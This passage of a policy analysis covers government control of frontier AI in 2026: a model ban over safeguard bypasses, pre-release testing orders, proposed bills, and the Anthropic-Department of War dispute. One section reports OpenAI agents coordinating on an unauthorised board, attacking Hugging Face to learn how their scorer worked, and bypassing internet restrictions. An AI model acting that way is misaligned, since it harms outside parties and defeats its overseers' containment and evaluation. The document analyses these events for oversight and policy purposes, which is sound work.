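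To judge the danger, officials needed to know how much more an attacker could do by bypassing Fable 5's safeguards than by using other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic kept online. Suppose an attacker could find 50 serious software weaknesses a month with the bypassed Fable 5. Taking Fable 5 away would reduce that number by only five if the attacker could find 45 with Opus 4.8, but by 40 if the attacker could find only 10. A good evaluation team could probably make a rough comparison like this within days.

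Such a comparison might have changed whether the department acted, but probably not the kind of order it issued. A bypass that works for a foreigner also works for an American criminal, and a foreign spy can borrow an American's account. Repairing the safeguard would have dealt with all of these users. The order probably singled out foreigners because export law is about transfers to them. Bloomberg Government reported doubts about whether that law covers merely using a model. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts", according to the company's statement in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

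The dates don't show why the department relented. Anthropic may have repaired the weakness, new tests may have reassured officials, or officials may have yielded to complaints from customers. Only the first two possibilities would suggest that technical work shortened the ban.

The ban still gave companies a strong commercial reason to invest in safeguards, since one weakness had taken a new product off the market for almost three weeks. But it may also have made them less willing to let outsiders look for weaknesses. If the government might ban a model after a researcher reports a bypass, the company has a reason to restrict such research or keep the results quiet. A published rule giving developers a few days to fix a weakness, unless the danger was immediate, would remove much of this problem.

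### Testing under Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the Fable order, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked companies to let the government test their most capable models before release. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, his former AI czar (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the draft would have given the government 90 days of access to a model, and the final order cut this to 30.

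That limits what testers can do. The biology trial described earlier needed eight weeks of laboratory sessions, which would have fit within 90 days but not 30. Cyber tests are much faster, and the order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities.

The procedure in the Federal Register works like this:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
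2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, decides this using a classified benchmark, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

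None of these steps gives officials a veto. The order also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software weaknesses and coordinate repairs. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend similar defences outside the model.

The government had already tested models through CAISI, its testing body, which had voluntary agreements with major developers covering chemical weapons and biosecurity as well as cyberattacks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). An agreement with Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI access to new models before and after release, but the agreements provided no public transparency and left out some frontier companies, according to the Congressional Research Service. The new order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge, and gives CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role. Ropes & Gray's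 *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier capabilities before deployment.

A secret benchmark has the advantage that companies can't train on its questions, but outsiders can't check those questions for mistakes either. OpenAI found widespread faults in the coding test SWE-bench Verified only because it could inspect the test. The order does allow officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they could open part of the process without publishing the questions.

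The government soon went further than the order's text. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a preview for a small group of partners, according to the Center for American Progress. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to this kind of access process becoming the long-term default. On 8 July, the administration cleared a broad launch. Officials had restricted GPT-5.6 about five weeks before the order's 1 August deadline for agencies to design the voluntary framework.

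The Center for American Progress argues that the Fable order worked as a threat, because OpenAI had seen a rival's models disappear two weeks earlier and was unlikely to refuse a request. This is a reasonable inference about OpenAI's motives, but still an inference. The Brennan Center (2026) had suggested on 16 June that the Fable ban might preview how the administration would regulate AI, and Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in individual companies without clear rules.

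The description of this system as de facto licensing has somewhat less independent support than it seems to, because Conner wrote both the October article in Lawfare and the one from the Center for American Progress. But the Foundation for American Innovation reached the same conclusion in June, before either article appeared, and the sequence of events fits that description well.

Some of the evidence on GPT-5.6 came from OpenAI, which had shown the government the models' capabilities before the launch. It is not known what persuaded officials to clear the model. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether better tests would have shortened the 12-day restriction, lengthened it or made no difference.

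This weakens the earlier conclusion that a regulator's authority raises the value of test-making. In that illustration, the value grew with a, the chance that the regulator acts on a failed test. For a researcher outside government, it also depends on r, here the chance that her improvement gets into the official test. Suppose a regulator with a published method acts on half of failed tests and has a 60 percent chance of adopting her improvement. The product of a and r is 0.30. If a secretive regulator acts on 90 percent of failed tests but has only a 10 percent chance of adopting her improvement, the product is 0.09. Her work is therefore more than three times as valuable under the first regulator, even though that regulator acts on fewer failed tests. She could do much more good under the secretive regulator if she worked inside it and had the necessary clearance.

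Secrecy also makes it hard to detect favouritism. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's, or give one political party early access. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. If officials published the standard and the reasons for each decision, outsiders could check whether similar models were treated alike, and better tests would then protect companies as well as the public.

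### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The attack came out of an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced cyberattacks, and it involved an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Government testing before release, as in the June order, would not have prevented the attack.

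On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than steal the answers.

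These findings affect which precautions make sense. Hiding the answers better may not stop agents that attack other systems to learn how they are being scored. It would have been more useful if the agents had been trying to get the answers themselves. The hidden board also shows that testing one agent at a time isn't enough, because agents can share discoveries and divide up the work. Checking whether the agents could actually reach one another or the internet would have taken little effort compared with the damage, though that is easier to see afterwards.

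What followed is easy to present as a single chain from investigation to policy, but the dates support only parts of it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Relation to the investigations |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Eight days before METR and Redwood published |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run | Two days after publication |
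| 31 August | Anthropic describes its own pauses | Followed breaches by Anthropic's models too |
| About 25 September | OpenAI pauses more training and testing | Followed a new incident on 20 September |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Followed the reports by about a month |

The August pause covered reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. Axios reported it in an article about how OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after the attack, so the pause is strongly linked to the attack, and less strongly to the outside investigations. METR or Redwood may have shared findings privately before publishing, but OpenAI had already been investigating for about a month and didn't need their reports to know that something had gone badly wrong.

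Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. OpenAI's incident may have added to the pressure to act, but Anthropic's own failures were enough to justify these measures.

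News accounts conflict over what led to OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India reported that it followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training bypassed internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Neither account attributes it directly to the August reports.

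Technical evidence seems to have mattered most inside the companies, which can stop a training run without anyone's permission and have continued to delay work voluntarily. On 30 November, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Companies can also restart when they like, so researchers can't count on such delays lasting.

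### From the incident to the accord

The evidence had less obvious influence on the President. On 14 September, 19 days after the reports, Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown and said the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world was a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Two weeks later, he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump described it as morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

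Political pressure had grown quickly in between. On 16 September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards, citing the summer's "multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts. It also wanted mandatory, independent audits. The accord includes an external auditor but does not legally require audits. The incident probably helped make some official response necessary, and the investigations gave advocates better material, but Amodei's call for a slower pace and the coming elections could also explain the timing.

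The deadline for hiring auditors is 31 December, a month before the deadline for minimum standards, so an auditor who starts that day will have no agreed standards to check against for the first month. If companies hire auditors who understand monitoring and containment, those auditors could use the month to help write better standards. Otherwise, auditors may end up only checking whether each company has the right documents.

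The incident also influenced Congress. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous model slowed or shut down, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, is also associated with the incident, but it grew out of a draft from early June, so the incident can't have inspired its main ideas.

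The Kill Switch Act might not cover the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test with an unreleased model. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and only systems that a company offers to others. A better definition would cover any serious harm to outsiders, wherever the model was running when the incident began. Someone who had read the technical reports could have explained this to the bill's drafters in an afternoon, so such advice is unusually useful for the time it takes.

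### Three bills

Congress could replace these improvised arrangements with a law. In the first week of December it had three serious proposals, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a briefing from the news site Transformer. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have drafted the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she first introduced with Jay Obernolte.

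All three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in who tests the models and how easily officials could stop a release.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations licensed by Commerce |
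| Who can block a release | The Commerce Secretary | The regulator, by refusing approval | Commerce, through emergency orders |
| Federal safety standard | Binding | A model needs approval | None that binds |
| Timing | Emergency orders almost immediately, most duties after 18 months | Approval needed before each release | 180 days for officials to write three main sets of rules |

The timing for FRONTIER comes from the July version, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The act's emergency power applies to an imminent catastrophic risk. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.

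The SAFE AI Act would create the most demand for government evaluators, who would test models before internal use and before release. This would catch some dangers earlier than the June order does. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders, which would give a company in OpenAI's position after the Hugging Face attack a stronger financial reason to invest in alignment and containment. The bill's emergency power would apply when a model poses a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

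The draft would also let CAISI require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" and keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs, such as computing power, is fairly easy to check if the company cooperates, but a limit on how fast capabilities grow needs a measurement that both the company and a court would accept. Tests of the newest models have given widely differing results. Amodei's outline includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successor, which would avoid part of this difficulty because officials would only have to decide which models count as powerful.

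The draft's biggest weakness is its 18-month delay. If the draft became law in January 2027, most duties would begin in July 2028. Officials would have the emergency power much sooner, but without the regular tests that could help them decide when to use it. In the meantime, the government would have to rely on companies, outside researchers and whatever CAISI could learn through voluntary cooperation, which makes good evaluations more valuable during the delay.

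Limited funding could be another obstacle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that under a proposed system of federal assessments, a release check would constrain companies only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to carry it out. Split among five leading companies, CAISI's $10 million budget would provide $2 million a year for each and leave nothing for research or other work. The Institute still thinks that with about five companies to cover, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

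The other two bills would rely on such an industry. MONITOR would have private verifiers examine models that need federal approval, while FRONTIER would have them judge whether a company's own framework, if followed, keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low. That is harder to judge than whether the company has followed the framework, and someone would have to work out what makes a framework adequate. FRONTIER would therefore make research on safety cases more useful, even though it sets no federal safety standard.

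CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a fourth approach. Under Anthropic's draft, only Commerce could suspend a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the 50-person or $1 billion threshold. The Fable order would probably have failed under this rule unless officials had much stronger evidence than they gave Anthropic. The draft would make technical evidence decisive, but it could stop the government from acting on a real danger it couldn't yet prove. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers the draft fairly reasonable but weaker than FRONTIER.

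Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence, which their summary defines partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. To enforce the ban, officials would still need a test that identifies such systems, preferably before developers finish building them.

### Whether large developers gain

Market leaders might welcome rules that their challengers can't afford to follow. The opinion newsletter Amuse on X makes this argument against the FRONTIER bill in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, citing a Washington Examiner report that OpenAI's lobbyists support provisions of the bill. Its main objection is that licensed verifiers could be in short supply. If only three firms qualify as verifiers and getting an appointment takes nine months, a new company could run out of money while it waits.

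The bill's sponsors respond that it spares smaller developers by tying coverage to large AI investments, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. In the July version, only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need ongoing assessment by licensed verifiers. Other large developers would have to publish a framework and undergo annual audits.

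This answer works well for a new company but less well for one about to cross the threshold. By then, the leading companies may have contracts with the best verifiers and years of experience with the process. MONITOR could create a bigger problem, because a delay in approval would delay the release. Under FRONTIER, Congress's auditors would study the market for verifiers every year, which might reveal a shortage but would not train more verifiers. Researchers could help by making evaluations cheaper and faster. If an assessment costs $20 million, a company with $5 billion in revenue spends 0.4 percent of it, while a company with $500 million spends 4 percent. If better methods cut the cost to $2 million, the smaller company would spend 0.4 percent.

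OpenAI's support is also poor evidence that the bill would make AI safer. A company may want a rule because it hurts competitors, because it restrains everyone equally, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, or because it replaces unpredictable orders from the White House. After what happened to GPT-5.6, the last reason alone could explain OpenAI's support.

### The President's opposition

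Trump has opposed binding limits while his administration has restricted models more forcefully than any before it. CNA reports that he dismissed calls for a slowdown as "negative forces". His June order disclaims any mandatory licensing, yet Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR's licensing system in effect formalises the administration's current approach. He may object less to official control over models than to a law that would also govern how officials use that control.

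Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to Lau and colleagues. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so a united Democratic party would be 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. One Republican sponsors SAFE, and none sponsors the other two bills.

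The bills could still pass if another incident changed Republican votes or if Trump accepted a compromise. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped in September for a December floor vote on a package that could include FRONTIER, but he is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill. A researcher who takes the government job in early 2027 would therefore probably work at first under the unpublished framework. Before accepting, she could ask whether officials must record how they used her results, and whether a finding that a model is safe enough can lift a restriction as easily as a finding of danger can impose one.

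## How state control affects who does safety research and whom it serves

A government that controls frontier models also controls who may study them and who may give them orders. Both powers could make technical safety research less valuable. Researchers outside a closed project may study the wrong systems or produce results that nobody inside the project reads. A method that makes a model follow instructions works just as well when an official's instructions are bad.

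### What outsiders can't see

The US military already uses models that the public can't. Since March 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude Gov differs from the commercial product in that its terms of use permit offensive cyber operations and its monitoring system gives each prompt a risk score but can't intervene. A university team that measures how often the public Claude refuses dangerous requests therefore learns little about Claude Gov.

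Even Anthropic's own safety staff can't read the Department's prompts or the risk scores. Cloud companies and the Department test each new model before anyone uses it in operations, and Anthropic only responds to their feedback. With Claude Gov, only the Department can collect the kind of evidence that OpenAI got from limited internal use of a new model.

Some outside research would still be useful to a closed project. For example, the training methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found on small models still worked on larger ones. A finding about training in general is more likely to apply to a hidden system than a finding about the quirks of one product, so a researcher who expects more secrecy has a reason to prefer general questions. But she couldn't check whether her method worked on the hidden system.

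She could try to get inside, but that takes time. Anthropic was vetted for 18 months before it received a Top Secret facility clearance, though vetting one person may be quicker than vetting a company. Under Greenblatt's Plan B, the American government has a lead of one to three years, so a safety team that spent the first 18 months waiting for clearance would miss at least half of that lead.

Rules based on nationality can also exclude researchers. The June order against Fable 5 suspended access even for Anthropic's foreign employees. Such a rule may do harm out of proportion to the number of people it excludes, because some projects depend on particular specialists. If 30 percent of the specialists in a field are foreign nationals, a project that needs three of them, chosen without regard to nationality, has about a 66 percent chance of losing at least one.

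### Washington first, London second

A testing body can have money and skilled staff and still lose access if the models belong to another country's companies. UK AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. In September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access, the first time the company had left it out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He also said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

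Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that a senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that it had followed this policy with every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

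On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of American policy after British lobbying. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request went to OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example doesn't establish that AISI regained the access it had lost. Narayan was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but he warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

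The American explanation is reasonable for a model that can find weaknesses in software, because each extra organisation that holds the model before the repairs are done is another place it could leak from. How much harm the policy does depends on timing. If American and British testers each independently catch half of a model's dangerous flaws, together they catch 75 percent. If the British testers get the model only after its release, they can still find flaws, but customers will already have been exposed to a third of the flaws the two teams could have caught beforehand. If the Americans go first and the British still finish before release, very little is lost.

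The policy may also delay the better-funded team, since AISI's budget is far larger than CAISI's. The NSA and other American agencies can test models too, but their budgets for it are secret. A researcher at AISI would probably have more colleagues and equipment than one at CAISI, but a request from Washington could end her access to the models she was hired to test.

### What a state can give researchers

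A state can also give researchers access that a company or university can't. In Britain, two government pilots used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, according to NDTV Profit, and officials are trying to shorten the time it takes to patch them. Few outside researchers could get permission to search a government's systems this way.

Protection from theft may matter even more. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to keep determined states from stealing model weights. A thief could remove a model's safeguards and eliminate the lead time its developer had planned to spend on safety. State security therefore benefits alignment researchers even if it slows their work.

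The same proposal would give alignment research a substantial place in a state project, with a separate team for each approach because nobody knows which will work. Technical staff would report on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list, and whenever "effective compute" grew by a set factor. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. In 2025, the leading companies' own safety frameworks required a new round of tests after different increases in effective compute: 2-fold at OpenAI, 4-fold at Anthropic and 6-fold at Google DeepMind. A 64-fold increase would therefore trigger six rounds at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

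The reports would go to the project's leaders, its internal auditors and a separate team that monitors risk. People outside the project might not see them, so it would benefit from outside research only if it kept some way for outsiders to share their findings. Suppose 500 outside researchers each have a 40 percent chance of getting a finding through to developers. Together they contribute as much as 200 insiders of equal ability. If secrecy cuts that chance to 5 percent, they contribute as much as 25. To make up the loss, the project would have to hire about 184 of the 500. A state could perhaps afford that, but enough of them would have to want the job and be able to get a clearance.

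### Obedient models and the people who command them

Much alignment research aims to make models do what their operators want. This protects everyone from a model that pursues its own goals, but not from the operators.

Let m be the chance that a powerful model escapes its operators' control and causes a catastrophe. If it doesn't, let b be the chance that the operators use it to seize power or hold on to it illegitimately, and let w be how bad that would be compared with the catastrophe. The expected loss is then

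m + (1 − m)bw

Alignment research that lowers m by one percentage point reduces the loss by 1 − bw points. If b is 20 percent and w is 0.5, the work keeps 90 percent of its value. If b is 80 percent and w is 1, it keeps only 20 percent. It does harm only if bw is greater than 1, which requires abuse of power to be worse than losing control of the model. If b is 20 percent, abuse would have to be more than five times as bad. Some people think a permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction, but most of the argument about obedient models is about how much value alignment research loses, and it loses little for moderate values of b and w.

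Work that lowers b by one point reduces the loss by (1 − m)w points. If w is 0.5, the reduction is 0.25 points when m is 50 percent and 0.45 points when m is 10 percent. Limits on the people in charge therefore become more valuable as alignment research succeeds, because operators can't do much with a model that doesn't follow their instructions.

State control could move b in either direction. Its supporters point out that every independent project is another chance for somebody reckless or malicious to get hold of a very powerful system. If each project has a 5 percent chance of ending up in such hands, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent with ten projects and just under 10 percent with two. Governments may also be more patient than companies that have to satisfy investors. But a government already has an army and a police force, and a president with an obedient and very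 capable AI might no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials who could refuse an illegal order. Rival states would also have more reason to race. The 5 percent risk per project would probably rise if two national projects replaced ten private ones, because people who want power would have more reason to capture them.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In the United States, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who decides how a model may be used. By early 2026, Anthropic had dropped most of its restrictions on military use but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses".

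On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. The Department formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws.

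The Department mainly argued that an elected government should decide how its military fights, within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), officials also worried that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. They had some evidence. Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that, under Anthropic's terms, the Department would have had to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

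Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues the Department's case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. That worry is fair because a commander needs to know whether a tool will work, even if the supplier has excellent reasons for restricting it.

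Anthropic answered most of the specific points. The disease control agency had used the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Its chief executive confirmed that the company had no objection to the operation an Anthropic executive had asked about. Once the Department had installed a model, Anthropic couldn't change it or shut it down, and the limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic also gave technical reasons for the limits. It thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. It offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

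Two courts then reached different results under different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* compares the definitions that account for much of the difference.

| | Federal court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
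| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Department acted | To retaliate for Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside, with a permanent injunction | Exclusion from the Department's supply chain stands |

The California court agreed that the Department could choose any supplier it liked, but objected to the punishment. In its view, nobody who feared sabotage would have threatened to compel Anthropic's services a few days before designating the company, or told it "we are very close here" in contract talks a day after. The D.C. Circuit didn't dispute the California court's reading of the narrower law, but decided by two votes to one that the 2018 law reaches further. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the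 decision and quotes the opinion at length.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, thinks this one has a better chance than most because one judge dissented and the two courts disagree. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

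For safety researchers, the most important part of the D.C. ruling concerns training. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no access to a model after delivery, but held that the company could still shape Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that this was enough to create a supply chain risk. Alignment training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests could therefore count against the company that sells the model. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking a designation.

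If the ruling stands, companies that sell to the military have a commercial reason to fund research on making models obey, and less reason to fund research on when models should refuse. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer suspects that the court's reasoning could extend well beyond AI, for instance to a cloud company that threatens to cut off a government customer for not paying its bills. A higher court could still narrow the ruling.

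Better technical evidence might have helped with parts of the dispute. Michael warned that Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors, though the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. Interpretability tools that let a buyer search a model for hidden behaviour would address that concern for every supplier. They wouldn't have saved this contract, because the government's remaining argument was that it didn't trust the company.

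Reliability tests might have done more than contract terms to limit autonomous weapons. Researchers can test whether Claude can distinguish a soldier from a civilian, and a high error rate gives officials a reason to hold back regardless of what is permitted. Under an "all lawful uses" contract the Department makes the decision, so the person who runs its tests may have more influence than the person who writes the supplier's terms, assuming the Department acts on the results.

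### Limits that no single official can remove

Researchers can respond to the worry about obedient models by also building limits on the people who command them. Anthropic's two restrictions were a weak version of such limits because they were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. When Anthropic and the Department disagreed, the Department replaced Anthropic as its supplier.

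Training a model to refuse certain orders is a stronger limit. It constrains ordinary users, as well as officials who can't retrain the model, until a new version arrives. But it lasts only as long as the people who control the training want it to. Anthropic removed the unwanted refusals at the disease control agency fairly quickly. In a state-run project, the same official might command both the model and the team that trains it.

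Limiting the officials themselves requires dividing control among several people. Cryptographers have long known how to split a digital key so that, for example, any three of five holders can use it but fewer can't. A project could require such a key to load new weights or give a model access to weapons. Suppose each holder has a 30 percent chance of going along with an abusive order. If the five decide independently, the order gets at least three approvals about 16 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a single official. If each has a 90 percent chance of approving a legitimate order, it passes 99 percent of the time. Requiring all five holders would cut the chance of abuse to 0.2 percent, but would block about four in ten legitimate orders.

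These numbers depend on the holders' independence. If a president can appoint all five and dismiss them at will, the chance of abuse could be close to 30 percent again, however good the cryptography. The holders should therefore answer to different institutions, such as Congress, the courts and perhaps an ally. It should also take several people to give a model more power but only one to pause it. Otherwise a safeguard against tyranny could stop somebody from switching off a dangerous system.

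*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes that Congress create a board of technical experts with binding authority over training new models and expanding a system's permissions. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. An employee who disagreed with a decision could remain anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case, and the project would have to resolve the complaint, not just record it. The project would also prepare a plan in case insiders tried to seize power.

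The design draws on interviews with experts and on older institutions, not on trials with an AI project, so it is unknown how well it would work in practice. Hardware such as the guarantee processor described earlier could in principle enforce some of the board's decisions. But a government could tamper with chips in its own buildings more easily than with chips in someone else's.

Courts are the only external limit discussed here that has been tested in practice, and the results were mixed. The California court set aside a designation and found that the government had violated the Constitution, but its ruling came six months after the President's order, and the Department's exclusion survived under the other law. A court can still correct a wrongful contract decision after six months, but that would be far too slow to stop someone from misusing a powerful model over a weekend, so technical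 limits would have to prevent misuse until a judge could act.

Research on these limits needs people who understand cryptography and secure hardware, and lawyers who can say which institution should hold which key. It also needs adversarial tests. A government could start with a harmless system, ask a team of insiders to get an unauthorised order through, and publish how often they succeed. That would cost little compared with a frontier training run.

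### What rival states could share

The dispute over British access was between close allies, and rivals will share less. Business Standard reports that Trump has dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". But two governments can exchange some safety research without a common regulator, and each benefits if the other avoids a disaster that would hurt both.

Suppose sharing a safety method would cut the chance that a rival causes a global disaster from 10 to 6 percent, but would also make the rival's models somewhat more useful. If the disaster would be ten times as bad for the sharing country as losing the race, sharing is worthwhile unless it raises the rival's chance of winning by more than 40 percentage points. That threshold falls to 20 points if the rival uses half of the safety gain to take more risk. Few single methods would change a race that much. A government that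 considers losing the race as bad as the disaster should refuse to share the method if doing so raises the rival's chance of winning by more than 4 points, or 2 if the rival takes more risk in this way.

Verification tools are among the easiest things to share, because both sides of an agreement need to trust them and tools such as network taps don't make anyone's models more capable. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends international work on verification standards even for an American project that is trying to stay ahead. But each side might be tempted to look for flaws in the shared design and keep them secret in case it later wants to cheat. Joint teams that attack the tools and publish the results would reduce that temptation, though a state could still run a second team in secret.

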